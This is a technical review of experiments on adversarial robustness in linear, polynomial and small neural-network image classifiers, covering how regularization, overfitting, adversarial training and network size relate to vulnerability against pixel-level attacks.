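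An experiment could use the MNIST 3s and 7s, shrunk to 10×10 pixels to keep the expansion manageable. Degree 2 then gives 5,151 features and degree 3 gives 176,851. The experimenter should use the same training and test images for every degree, and tune the penalty at each degree until the training errors agree. Otherwise, a higher degree might look worse only because it fits the training data more closely. Matching training errors is not very informative once every degree reaches zero, so the experiment should cover a range of penalties, from one that clearly underfits to almost none.

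The features also need comparable scales, because a penalty on squared weights falls hardest on features with small values. Standardizing each feature to variance 1 solves this problem but magnifies features that are rarely nonzero. Suppose two independent pixels are each white in 1% of images and black in the rest. Their product is nonzero in only one image in 10,000, so standardizing multiplies it by about 100, but multiplies each pixel by only about 10. The experiment should therefore run both with and without standardization.

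The attack has to change the raw pixels, because distances in feature space can be a misleading measure of robustness. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation has a closed form at degree 1 and can be found by an exact algorithm at degree 2, so comparing these two degrees need not depend on how well an attack works. At degree 3, a gradient attack would give only a lower bound on adversarial error.

Finally, a control should add parameters without letting the classifier represent new functions. Giving the classifier 51 copies of each pixel nearly matches the number of degree-2 features, but the score is still linear in x. A total weight v on one pixel adds v² to the penalty without copies, but only v²/51 when spread evenly over 51 copies, so the penalty coefficient must be 51 times as large to produce the same classifier. If the degree-2 classifier is more vulnerable than this control at the same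 training error, the number of parameters is not the reason.

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, ran an experiment similar to this control. They trained logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s at sizes from 10×10 to 36×36 pixels. They enlarged the 28×28 originals by repeating pixels, so the largest images contain no new information, and they increased the penalty in proportion to the number of pixels. Their adversary could change repeated pixels separately, so they divided distances to the boundary by the square root of the number of pixels. After this adjustment, both accuracy and distance were almost the same at every size. Extra parameters that don't let a linear classifier represent new functions therefore seem to do little harm if the penalty increases with their number.

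### Boundary tilting

The nearest centroid classifier assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, so its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. Tanay and Griffin describe any other linear classifier by the angle θ between its weight vector and this direction. If the classes are equally common, the average distance from the training examples to the boundary is

½‖μ1 − μ−1‖2 · cos θ,

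where μ1 and μ−1 are the class means and misclassified examples count as negative. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive this formula and use the average as their measure of robustness. It is largest for the nearest centroid classifier and falls to zero as θ approaches 90°.

A boundary can tilt far without changing many predictions if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. For Gaussian data with a millionth of the usual variance in one direction, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs. If this tilt is directly away from the boundary of the nearest centroid classifier, the average distance from the inputs to the boundary falls by a factor of about 6.

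To test whether overfitting causes such tilting, they replaced 5% of their black and white half-images with pure noise, so no classifier could have a clean error below 2.5%. A support vector machine with a suitable penalty had a training error of 2.2% and an angle of 2.9°. Without a penalty, it separated even the pure-noise images, which reduced the training error to zero and tilted the boundary to 87°. By the formula above, the average distance to the boundary fell from about 34 to 1.6. This is strong evidence that overfitting can make a linear classifier vulnerable, because the data and the number of features stayed the same.

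The relationship was less simple when Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the MNIST 3s and 7s at seven penalty strengths. The angle was 4.3° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest, and in between it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter that weakens the penalty. Test error was lowest at the middle setting. At the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, as expected from overfitting.

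If the rise in angle were exactly linear, the most accurate classifier would have an angle of about 44° and would keep 72% of the greatest possible average distance. Weakening the penalty further would lower this to 13%. So most of the lost robustness coincided with overfitting, and a stronger penalty would recover it while improving clean accuracy. Recovering the remaining 28% would reduce accuracy, because in that range the tilt helps the classifier separate the digits.

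*Adversarial Examples, Explained* (Tanay, 2018) shows the same effect for 2s and 3s, using images rather than error rates. The perturbation that changes a digit's label is barely visible and hard to interpret under a weak penalty, but under a strong one it is clearly visible and looks like the difference between the average 2 and the average 3. Tanay concludes that adversarial examples in binary linear classification are mainly due to overfitting. This conclusion is stronger than the results for 3s and 7s support.

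Tanay and Griffin later trained 81 support vector machines for each of the 45 pairs of digits, with 3,000 training images per class. A weak penalty minimised training error, a strong one maximised the average distance, and an intermediate one minimised test error. Whether the boundary tilted severely depended on how hard the two digits were to separate.

A large average distance doesn't guarantee a low adversarial error. The offset b cancels out of this average, so a badly placed boundary can misclassify almost a whole class without lowering the average distance. This happened with very strong penalties, which produced the right angle but a poor offset and very high clean error.

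Vilucchio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about low-variance directions, counting only consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged. An unnecessary weight on a nearly constant input adds little clean error but gives an adversary an effective direction of attack. Suppose the true label is the sign of x1, which has variance 1, and a classifier uses the score x1 + 10x2. If x2 has variance 1, the clean error is 47%, and moving x2 by 0.05 can flip the predicted label of only 4% of inputs. If x2 has variance 0.0001, the clean error is 3%, but the same move can flip 38%.

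### Why an ℓ2 penalty limits the tilt

Multiplying w and b by a constant leaves the boundary in place, so it is not obvious why a penalty on the length of w should affect the boundary's angle. The explanation is that the length determines which examples influence training. Tanay and Griffin write the score as ‖w‖2·d(x), where d(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary. The logistic loss is then

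log(1 + e^(−‖w‖2·y·d(x))).

If ‖w‖2 is 10, an example at distance 1 on the correct side has a loss of 0.00005, and one at distance 1 on the wrong side has a loss of 10. Training therefore rotates the boundary to suit the few misclassified examples and ignores most of the others. If ‖w‖2 is 0.1, the two losses are 0.64 and 0.74. In this range, the loss is close to

log 2 − ½‖w‖2·y·d(x),

so every example has nearly the same influence. Lowering the average loss then means raising the average distance to the boundary, which pulls the classifier towards the nearest centroid classifier.

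This argument depends on measuring the length of w in pixel space. Tanay and Griffin trained two more support vector machines on the 3s and 7s after common forms of preprocessing, with the penalty chosen for accuracy. Standardizing each pixel gave a clean error of 1.2%, but the boundary's angle in pixel space was 86°. Whitening, which rotates the data into uncorrelated directions and rescales each to variance 1, gave a clean error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°. After whitening, an image and its adversarial example were about 10⁻¹⁸ apart, so even random noise could change the label.

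Both forms of preprocessing change only how strongly the ℓ2 penalty applies to each weight, not which functions a linear classifier can represent. After standardization, the penalty for a given weight on the original pixel is a million times smaller if the pixel has standard deviation 0.001 than if it has standard deviation 1. The classifier can then tilt along the least variable directions with almost no increase in the penalty. Polynomial features raise the same concern, because their weights also have no fixed relationship to distances between images. Low error on clean images with a well-tuned ℓ2 penalty is therefore poor evidence that a polynomial classifier is robust.

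### The most accurate classifier was the most vulnerable

In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) compared 14 logistic regression models on the MNIST 3s and 7s. They varied the number of bits used to store each weight, the starting weights, the use of adversarial training, and pruning, which removes some weights. For most models, the starting weights were the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, and for a linear model it finds the most damaging change within that limit. The table gives seven of the results.

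| Weights | Training | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | Adversarial | 3.0% | 81.2% |
| 1-bit | Ordinary, random start | 3.3% | 66.0% |
| 32-bit | Adversarial | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| 1-bit, pruned | Ordinary | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| 8-bit | Ordinary | 4.2% | 15.2% |
| 32-bit | Ordinary | 5.0% | 18.9% |
| 2-bit | Ordinary | 5.3% | 47.8% |

Models with lower clean error tended to have higher adversarial error, but the pattern is weak. The correlation between the two errors is −0.48 across all 14 models and −0.23 without the most accurate model, which had the highest adversarial error despite adversarial training. Two models with a clean error of 3.3% had adversarial errors of 66.0% and 17.7%.

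Galloway and colleagues recommend aiming for a clean error of at least about 5% on this task, because they believe that lower errors require memorising peculiarities of the data. The 32-bit model with adversarial training is a counterexample, with a clean error of 3.3% and almost the same robustness as the best model. The results also do not show that overfitting caused the vulnerability, because Galloway and colleagues do not list training errors, and clean error varied by only 2.3 percentage points while adversarial error varied by 66. The comparison shows only that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, even among linear classifiers of the same 784 pixels.

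### Weight decay and adversarial training

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) tested how much robustness weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, could add to the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked. They used the same digits and the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*.

| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
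| Published baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference between the average digits, without training | 5.2% | 60% |
| ℓ2 penalty, starting from that difference | 4% | 59% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty, random start | 4% | 64% |
| Strong ℓ1 penalty, random start | 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | 4% | 29% |

The first ℓ2 penalty reduced adversarial error by 40 percentage points and raised clean error by 2.4. Galloway and colleagues consider this a worthwhile tradeoff and describe most adversarial examples as a form of overfitting. But the baseline's generalization gap was at most 1.6 points, so closing it cannot account directly for a 40-point improvement. The rise in clean error suggests that the penalty made the classifier simpler than the most accurate one, as the strongest penalties did in the tilting experiments. The baseline also came from a different paper, so the penalty was not the only difference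 between the two classifiers.

A budget of 0.25 is large for this task. Galloway and colleagues found that some of the attacked digits were ambiguous even to people, so an adversarial error of zero may not be possible or desirable.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Adversarial training concentrated the weights on a few pixels, so an adversary could reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance by turning a small number of pixels white. An ordinary classifier resisted this attack but not the ℓ∞ attack, and the first classifier with an ℓ2 penalty was reasonably robust to both. A very strong ℓ1 penalty reduced error under the ℓ∞ attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues warn against treating one score as evidence of general robustness.

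Megyeri and colleagues varied the ℓ2 penalty more systematically. On the 3s and 7s, a stronger penalty moved the boundary farther from the data throughout the range they tested, while accuracy declined. Choosing the penalty by accuracy alone therefore gave a vulnerable classifier. On artificial data from two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction, one classifier could be both the most accurate and the most robust. The nearest centroid classifier is the most accurate for such data, so tilting the boundary does not improve accuracy.

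They also found that distance to the boundary takes longer to converge during training than accuracy does. In 784 dimensions, a randomly oriented boundary through the origin is typically about 0.8 from the point (1, 1, …, 1), whereas the best boundary is 28 away. Training can quickly find a direction that classifies well but still has a large random component, which keeps the boundary close to the data. On the MNIST digits with a weak penalty, the distance rose to a peak, then fell as the weights grew. Stopping training too early or too late can leave a classifier vulnerable.

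### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation within a budget of ε lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. Write m for y·f(x) before the attack. Since the logistic loss never falls faster than its argument rises,

log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖*)) ≤ log(1 + e^(−m)) + ε‖w‖*.

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, where the effective penalty varies between examples. For small ε, the attack adds about ε‖w‖*/(1 + e^m) to the loss, which is 95% of the full penalty at m = −3, 50% at m = 0 and 5% at m = 3.

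Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the penalty can fade once the classifier is confident. Galloway and colleagues object that large budgets prevent the classifier from becoming confident. In their experiments, training with a budget of 0.5 failed completely. No classifier could have succeeded, because a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image the same solid grey when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

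For support vector machines, the equivalence can be exact. Tanay and Griffin cite a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that relates robustness to regularization in these classifiers. Suppose an adversary has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples. The support vector machine's loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), never rises by more than y·f(x) falls, so the attack can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖*. Using the whole budget on one example with y·f(x) ≤ 1 produces this maximum increase. If such an example exists, the worst-case total loss is therefore exactly the ordinary total loss plus c‖w‖*.

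In linear regression, the worst squared error for an example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)².

If the model fits the example exactly, the first term is zero and only the penalty ε²‖w‖*² remains. Smaller weights that leave a small error can often reduce the total, so adversarial training discourages exact fitting. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* also compares adversarial training with methods that shrink the parameters.

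The ℓ∞ version tends to remove weak inputs. Suppose the average of y·xj is sj for some input xj. While scores are small and the loss is nearly linear, a weight wj of the right sign raises the average of y·f(x) by |wj·sj|, but the attack lowers it by ε|wj|. The weight therefore helps only if |sj| exceeds ε. Chalasani, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning and Explainability in Structured Datasets*, observed this kind of selection in logistic regression. Adversarial training shrank the weights of weakly predictive and non-predictive features more efficiently than ordinary training, with only a slight loss of performance on unperturbed test data.

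### Why polynomial features break the equivalence

With polynomial features, a perturbation δ changes the score by

w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)),

and the largest possible change depends on x as well as w. Take the score x² − 2x, which has a weight of −2 on x and 1 on x². A perturbation of up to 0.1 can change this score by at most 0.01 at x = 1, but by 0.41 at x = −1. No norm of the weights can equal both numbers.

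Adversarial training therefore penalises the score's steepness near the training examples, not the length of the weight vector. If all the training examples were close to x = 1, doubling both weights would barely increase the attack's effect, but it would double the score's slope at x = −1. A norm penalty would discourage the larger weights regardless of where the examples were.

A norm penalty still gives a guarantee for polynomial features, but the guarantee weakens with degree. For the polynomial kernel ((x·x′ + 1)/2)^k and inputs of length at most 1, a weight vector of length W allows a slope of at most

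W√(k(k + 1))/2.

This is 0.71W at degree 1 and 1.73W at degree 3. The same penalty strength can therefore allow steeper functions at higher degrees, although training may produce a lower slope.

Adversarial training also becomes harder. The worst-case logistic loss is still convex in w, because it is the maximum of a set of convex functions, one for each perturbation. But evaluating that loss requires finding the worst perturbation, which Awasthi and colleagues proved is NP-hard at degree 2 for ℓ∞ attacks. An experiment that uses gradient attacks may therefore train against weaker perturbations than intended.

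### Robust overfitting without label noise

Adversarial training can overfit. With enough input features, a linear classifier can label every training example correctly even under attack, and further training then drives the worst-case logistic loss towards zero. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that this further training can increase adversarial error on new data, even when every training label is correct.

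Their experiment used 1,000 training examples with 8,000 independent Gaussian inputs each. The true label was the sign of the first input, so the other 7,999 were irrelevant. They trained logistic regression against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, with and without a ridge penalty, and recorded the errors during training for the version without one. A suitable ridge penalty and early stopping both avoided an exact fit to the training data, and each gave lower clean error and lower adversarial error than training to convergence without a penalty.

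The attack may itself introduce label noise. About 8% of examples have a first input within 0.1 of zero, so the adversary can move them across the true boundary while training keeps their old labels. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with consistent perturbations, which leave the first input unchanged. Robust overfitting persisted, so it requires neither wrong labels nor perturbations across the true boundary.

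Without a penalty, training approaches the classifier with the largest margin on the attacked training examples, measured relative to the length of its weight vector. That margin can depend on chance patterns in the irrelevant inputs, which an adversary can then exploit. The classifier that is most robust on the training sample is therefore not the most robust on new data.

Their analysis of linear regression shows the trade-off more explicitly. The labels are noiseless values of a linear function whose weight vector has length 1. The ordinary ridge fit underestimates the true weight vector and also puts weight on perpendicular directions that have no effect on the label. These two errors contribute equally to clean risk, but a consistent attack can exploit only the perpendicular weights. A ridge penalty reduces the perpendicular weights but increases the underestimate. For an ℓ2 budget of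 0.4, their formula gives the following risks, with the ridge penalty chosen to minimise risk under attack.

| Inputs per example | Fit | Clean risk | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exact | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Ridge | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4.5 | Exact | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| 4.5 | Ridge | 0.85 | 0.97 |

With 4.5 inputs per example, the exact fit has a higher risk under attack than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1. The ridge fit is more robust in both cases, but unlike in the classification experiment, it is less accurate on clean data. The benefit is also small here, as the penalty reduces the risk under attack by 3% with 2 inputs per example and by 7% with 4.5.

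## Experiments on small neural networks

A search of the literature found no experiment that trains a neural network on explicitly expanded inputs and then attacks the original pixels. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) comes closest. It compares regression on explicit polynomial features with convolutional networks, but corrupts the test images at random instead of attacking them. In one comparison, the networks were more accurate until the added noise reached a standard deviation of 0.3, after which polynomial regression was. When a black patch covered part of the image, polynomial regression became more accurate than the networks in one comparison, once the patch reached about 55 pixels (7% of the image), but never did in another.

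Resistance to random damage is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, since random perturbations usually must be much larger than adversarial ones to change a label. The other evidence, also indirect, comes from polynomial networks, which learn products of the inputs, and from experiments that make ordinary networks wider.

### Why a wider network is not an expanded one

A network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output has 78,601 parameters. If it receives the degree-2 expansion of the image instead, it has about 30.9 million. Without the expansion, the network would need about 39,250 hidden units to reach the same count.

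The two large networks differ in the shape of the kink each hidden unit can produce. A unit of the form max(0, w·x + c) has a kink along a flat surface, and widening the network adds more of these. On expanded inputs, the kink lies wherever a quadratic function is zero, so a single unit can have a circular kink. A wide network can approximate a circle with many flat pieces, but it has to learn them during training.

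The input gradient of an expanded network also depends on how steep the feature map is. By the chain rule, it equals J(x)ᵀ times the network's gradient with respect to the features, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the feature map. For one input and the features x, x² and x³, the derivatives at x = 1 are 1, 2 and 3, which form a vector of length 3.7. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in feature space can therefore have a slope of 3.7 in x at that point. Widening a network does not add this factor, so evidence that wide networks are robust does not show that expanded networks are robust too.

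### Polynomial networks

A polynomial network computes a polynomial of its input without listing every feature. Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hadamard product in deep learning*, explain that a full expansion needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the degree. For 784 pixels and degree 4, there are about 16 billion features. One common design avoids this by having each hidden unit multiply k learned linear functions of the input:

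f(x) = C(U1x ∘ U2x ∘ … ∘ Ukx),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With degree 4, 100 hidden units and ten classes, this network has only 314,600 parameters. It can form only some of the polynomials of degree 4. If one entry of x is the constant 1, the products include lower-degree terms too. The circle score x1² + x2² − 1, for example, needs three hidden units, which compute x1·x1, x2·x2 and 1·1.

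Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets*, derived limits on both the Rademacher complexity and the Lipschitz constant of these networks. Write ‖U‖∞ for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of U, and suppose every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. For a single output and n training examples,

Rademacher complexity ≤ 2μλ√(2k log d / n),

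where μ limits ‖C‖∞ and λ limits the same norm of the matrix of weights that appears when each hidden unit's product is multiplied out. For ℓ∞ perturbations,

Lipschitz constant ≤ k‖C‖∞‖U1‖∞…‖Uk‖∞.

The complexity bound treats the network as a linear function of all d^k products of k coordinates. With more products, the best one matches random signs more closely by chance, but this agreement grows only with the square root of log(d^k) = k log d. The Lipschitz bound follows from the product rule. A perturbation of size ε changes the factor Uix by at most ε‖Ui‖∞, each of the other factors is no larger than its own norm, and any of the k factors can change. For the circle score, the bound is 2 × 3 = 6. This exceeds the true value of 4 because the bound also counts the constant unit, which no perturbation can change.

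Since λ is hard to control directly, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that it never needs to exceed the product ‖U1‖∞…‖Uk‖∞. This product then limits both overfitting and steepness, which makes it a candidate for a shared cause. With the product held fixed, going from degree 4 to degree 10 multiplies the complexity bound by 1.6 and the Lipschitz bound by 2.5. But the product can grow much faster. If every ‖Ui‖∞ is 2, it rises from 16 at degree 4 to 1,024 at degree 10.

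These are upper limits, and the Lipschitz bound is too loose to guarantee much. Let P be the product of all the norms, including that of C. No score can exceed P in size, so the top score can lead another by at most 2P. The bound guarantees a label only if the lead is more than 2kPε. At degree k = 10 and budget ε = 0.1, this threshold is already 2P, so the bound cannot certify any image, however small the norms are, and the evidence for robustness has to come from attacks.

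Zhu and colleagues enforced the limits by projection. After every ten training steps, they shrank any row of weights whose absolute values summed to more than a limit R. They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the first 50 without the limit. The networks had no activation functions, so multiplication was their only source of nonlinearity. The table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, and E-MNIST, which contains handwritten letters. The attacks, all ℓ∞, took either one gradient step of size 0.1 or 20 smaller steps within a budget of 0.1 or 0.3.

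| Data, degree and training | Clean | 1 step, 0.1 | 20 steps, 0.1 | 20 steps, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4, ordinary | 87.3% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4, projected | 87.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10, ordinary | 88.5% | 16.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10, projected | 88.7% | 44.7% | 47.9% | 30.5% |
| E-MNIST, 4, ordinary | 84.3% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
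| E-MNIST, 4, projected | 84.3% | 27.6% | 29.5% | 19.1% |
| E-MNIST, 10, ordinary | 89.3% | 15.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| E-MNIST, 10, projected | 90.6% | 37.1% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Projection raised accuracy under the 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1 by 23 to 46 percentage points, but raised clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. If the product of norms had been causing severe overfitting, limiting it should have improved clean accuracy much more. The comparison therefore establishes that most of the vulnerability was separate from any overfitting that projection could remove. It uses test accuracy alone, so it does not show how much the generalization gap shrank.

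The effect of degree depended on the training method and the attack. Without projection, the degree-10 networks were more accurate on clean images and less accurate under both 20-step attacks, as the hypothesis predicts. However, they were more accurate under the one-step attack, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. With projection, the higher degree made little difference on Fashion-MNIST and improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images on E-MNIST.

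The numbers for the projected networks are probably too favourable. A 20-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack with the same budget, but it did less in all four rows for projected networks. The longer attack apparently missed perturbations that the shorter one found. Zhu and colleagues report consistent results for two other attacks.

A convolutional network of degree 4 gained less on CIFAR-10. Projection raised its clean accuracy from 65.1% to 65.2%, its accuracy under the one-step attack from 6.0% to 15.1%, and its accuracy under the strongest attack from 0.4% to 11.7%.

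### How strong the limit should be

Accuracy under attack was highest when the limit R was near 1 (zero on Zhu and colleagues' logarithmic scale). Clean accuracy was highest at a somewhat looser limit, and very loose limits had no effect. An intermediate limit could therefore improve both accuracies, while a tighter one increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

Shrinking all the weights in one matrix by the same factor lowers both bounds but leaves every predicted label unchanged, so projection must work by changing which function the network learns. It probably does this by preventing large scores. With R = 1, every score stays between −1 and 1, and with ten classes the loss can't fall below about 0.80. Training then can't bring the loss on easy images close to zero by enlarging their scores, so these images continue to influence the boundary, as they do in logistic regression with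 a strong ℓ2 penalty.

In these networks, an ℓ2 penalty changed accuracy under the 20-step attacks by less than one percentage point on both greyscale image datasets. This may be because the penalty limits the sum of the squared weights, while the sum of their absolute values determines how far an ℓ∞ attack can shift a linear function. For a row of 784 weights of 0.01, the squares add up to only about 0.08, but the absolute values add up to 7.84. A penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the pixels, worked slightly better, but accuracy under the 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1 never exceeded 13%.

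Projection helped less after adversarial training. For the degree-10 network on E-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 68.4% to 68.5% under the 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1, and from 35.6% to 42.2% with a budget of 0.3.

*Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) trains networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations on two small medical and radar data sets. For these networks, the distance from an input to the decision boundary can be computed exactly. Adversarial training improved accuracy at every attack size, and stronger adversarial training increased robustness up to a point. The experiment compares training methods, so it does not show the effect of polynomial degree.

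### Sensitivity and the generalization gap

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, an early large study of ordinary networks, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) found that sensitivity and overfitting rise together, but not because of network size. They trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. For each test image they computed the Jacobian norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels, and then averaged it over images. This norm measures how much small random noise changes the probabilities.

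The experiments included only networks that fitted the training data perfectly or nearly so, so differences in test accuracy were differences in the generalization gap. Networks with a larger Jacobian norm tended to have a larger gap. Changing a single choice also tended to move the norm and the gap in the same direction. For instance, random labels increased both, and data augmentation (adding shifted copies of the training images) reduced both. Among 2,160 networks that fitted all of the CIFAR-10 training data, the one with the best test accuracy had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data.

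Novak and colleagues also followed a network's output along ellipses through MNIST training images. The output was much more stable and had fewer kinks near those images than between them. In the wave classifier, by contrast, the score fell steeply beside every training point. The networks may therefore fit their data less harmfully, although measurements at separate points on an ellipse could miss very narrow dips.

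The Jacobian norm describes sensitivity to random noise, not adversarial error, and it depends on the size of the scores. With two classes, multiplying a linear classifier's weights by ten raises a score of 2 to 20 and makes the derivative of the probability with respect to the input about five million times smaller, without moving the boundary. Novak and colleagues found that some misclassified images had far smaller Jacobian norms than correctly classified ones.

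*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) finds a one-to-one empirical relationship between adversarial vulnerability and sensitivity, measured as the average gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. It also finds that the last few points of accuracy require much larger gradients, so fitting the task better can increase sensitivity even if the network doesn't overfit. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* links sensitivity to the variance part of the loss, which comes from differences between training runs or samples. But a classifier that is fragile because it is too simple, like the linear classifier on the line images, need not have a large variance.

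### Early experiments on network size

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the width of Inception v3, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, from half to twice its usual number of filters. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. They suggest that larger networks may overfit in some respect, but any such overfitting did not show up in clean accuracy, which kept rising with width.

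With adversarial training, wider networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks and usually more robust to multi-step attacks. The one-step results greatly overstated robustness. With pixel changes of up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the adversarially trained network of normal width had an accuracy of 74.0% under a one-step attack but 7.5% under a multi-step version of the same attack. The network without adversarial training had an accuracy of 5.5% under the multi-step attack.

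A network trained on one-step attacks correctly classified 76.6% of clean inputs and 88.7% of inputs perturbed by that attack. A true worst-case attack could not raise accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network learns to recognise the label from the pattern that the attack adds.

Madry and colleagues (2017) reported that larger networks were more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both with and without adversarial training. Their experiments are a main source for the view that robustness requires capacity. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated the comparison with standard training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 26 small convolutional networks of five types with between about 10,000 and 1 million parameters. The average of clean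 and adversarial accuracy rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, but some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

That average can rise just because clean accuracy improves. If a small network scores 60% on clean images and 30% under attack, and a large one scores 80% and 40%, both lose half their accuracy to the attack. Borji therefore divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. Larger networks still did better, but by a smaller margin. Borji's strongest attack used 20 gradient steps and might still have failed more often on the larger networks.

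### How attacks fail on wide networks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with the same weight decay throughout. Under a standard gradient attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1, the network 16 times as wide as the narrowest was 10.14 percentage points more accurate. After they corrected two problems with the attack, the advantage fell to 0.41 points. The correction was smaller under other attacks, but they generally found that standard attacks overestimated the robustness of wide networks.

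Most of the error came from vanishing loss gradients, the numerical failure that large scores can cause. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this by making the attack target the second most likely class. If the correct class scores 20 higher than that class, the loss for the correct label is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the loss for the second class is about 20, and its gradient gives the attack a usable direction.

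The other problem was non-differentiability. A rectified unit, max(0, z), passes no gradient while z is negative, but a perturbation can make z positive and switch the unit on. A perturbation can also change which value a max pooling unit keeps as the largest of several neighbouring values. In one network, a single-step attack of size 8/255 switched 7.7% of the rectified units and 20.6% of the pooling units, so the gradient at the starting point no longer matched the units that were active after the attack. The correction computes the gradient with smooth substitutes for these functions but leaves the network unchanged.

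Some networks only take more steps to attack successfully. A network with excessive weight decay had an accuracy of 7.11% after five attack steps, compared with 0.12% for a network without regularization. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with weight decay was below 0.1% too.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that a standard attack exaggerated the effect of pruning on robustness. As they removed weights from a large network trained without weight decay, its accuracy under that attack fell by more than 25 percentage points, which made robustness appear to require capacity. Under corrected attacks, the change was less than 1 point. With weight decay, pruning raised accuracy by 3.5 points under the standard attack, making capacity appear harmful, but changed it by less than 0.4 points under corrected attacks.

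The 0.41-point result doesn't rule out a benefit from width at other attack budgets. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network often has almost no accuracy left under a strong attack, and two networks with accuracy near zero can't differ by much. Comparing them over a range of budgets avoids this problem.

### Later comparisons of size

In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, and tested them on 1,000 images. Larger networks had lower error over the range of perturbation budgets, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gradient attacks. The same trend appeared under AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a random search that uses no gradients. An automated check for six known kinds of attack failure found none.

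This is better evidence than the earlier replications, but it concerns capacity rather than overfitting. Clean error also fell as the networks grew, and Gupta and colleagues kept the version of each network that was most accurate on separate validation images. This works like early stopping, so even the largest networks had less opportunity to fit peculiarities of the training data.

They also estimated Lipschitz constants. The usual upper bound, which multiplies together a bound for each layer, was too loose to show any benefit from size. A lower bound computed from gradients at noisy copies of the test images was more informative. For the fully connected and residual networks, this bound was smaller when accuracy under attack was higher. This is consistent with the law of robustness, under which larger models can have smoother fits but training is not guaranteed to find them.

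Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, argue that the raw parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity. They use effective dimensionality, which depends on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change:

Σ λi/(λi + z).

The λi are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss with respect to the weights, and z is a positive constant. With z = 1 and eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01, the sum is about 1.9. This three-parameter model therefore has about two effective dimensions, because directions in which the loss is almost flat add very little to the sum.

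Effective dimensionality was measured for several families of standard vision networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Larger networks usually had lower effective dimensionality, and networks with lower effective dimensionality usually lost less accuracy under attack. The exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR data. Within a family, networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, but parameter count was a poor predictor of robustness across families.

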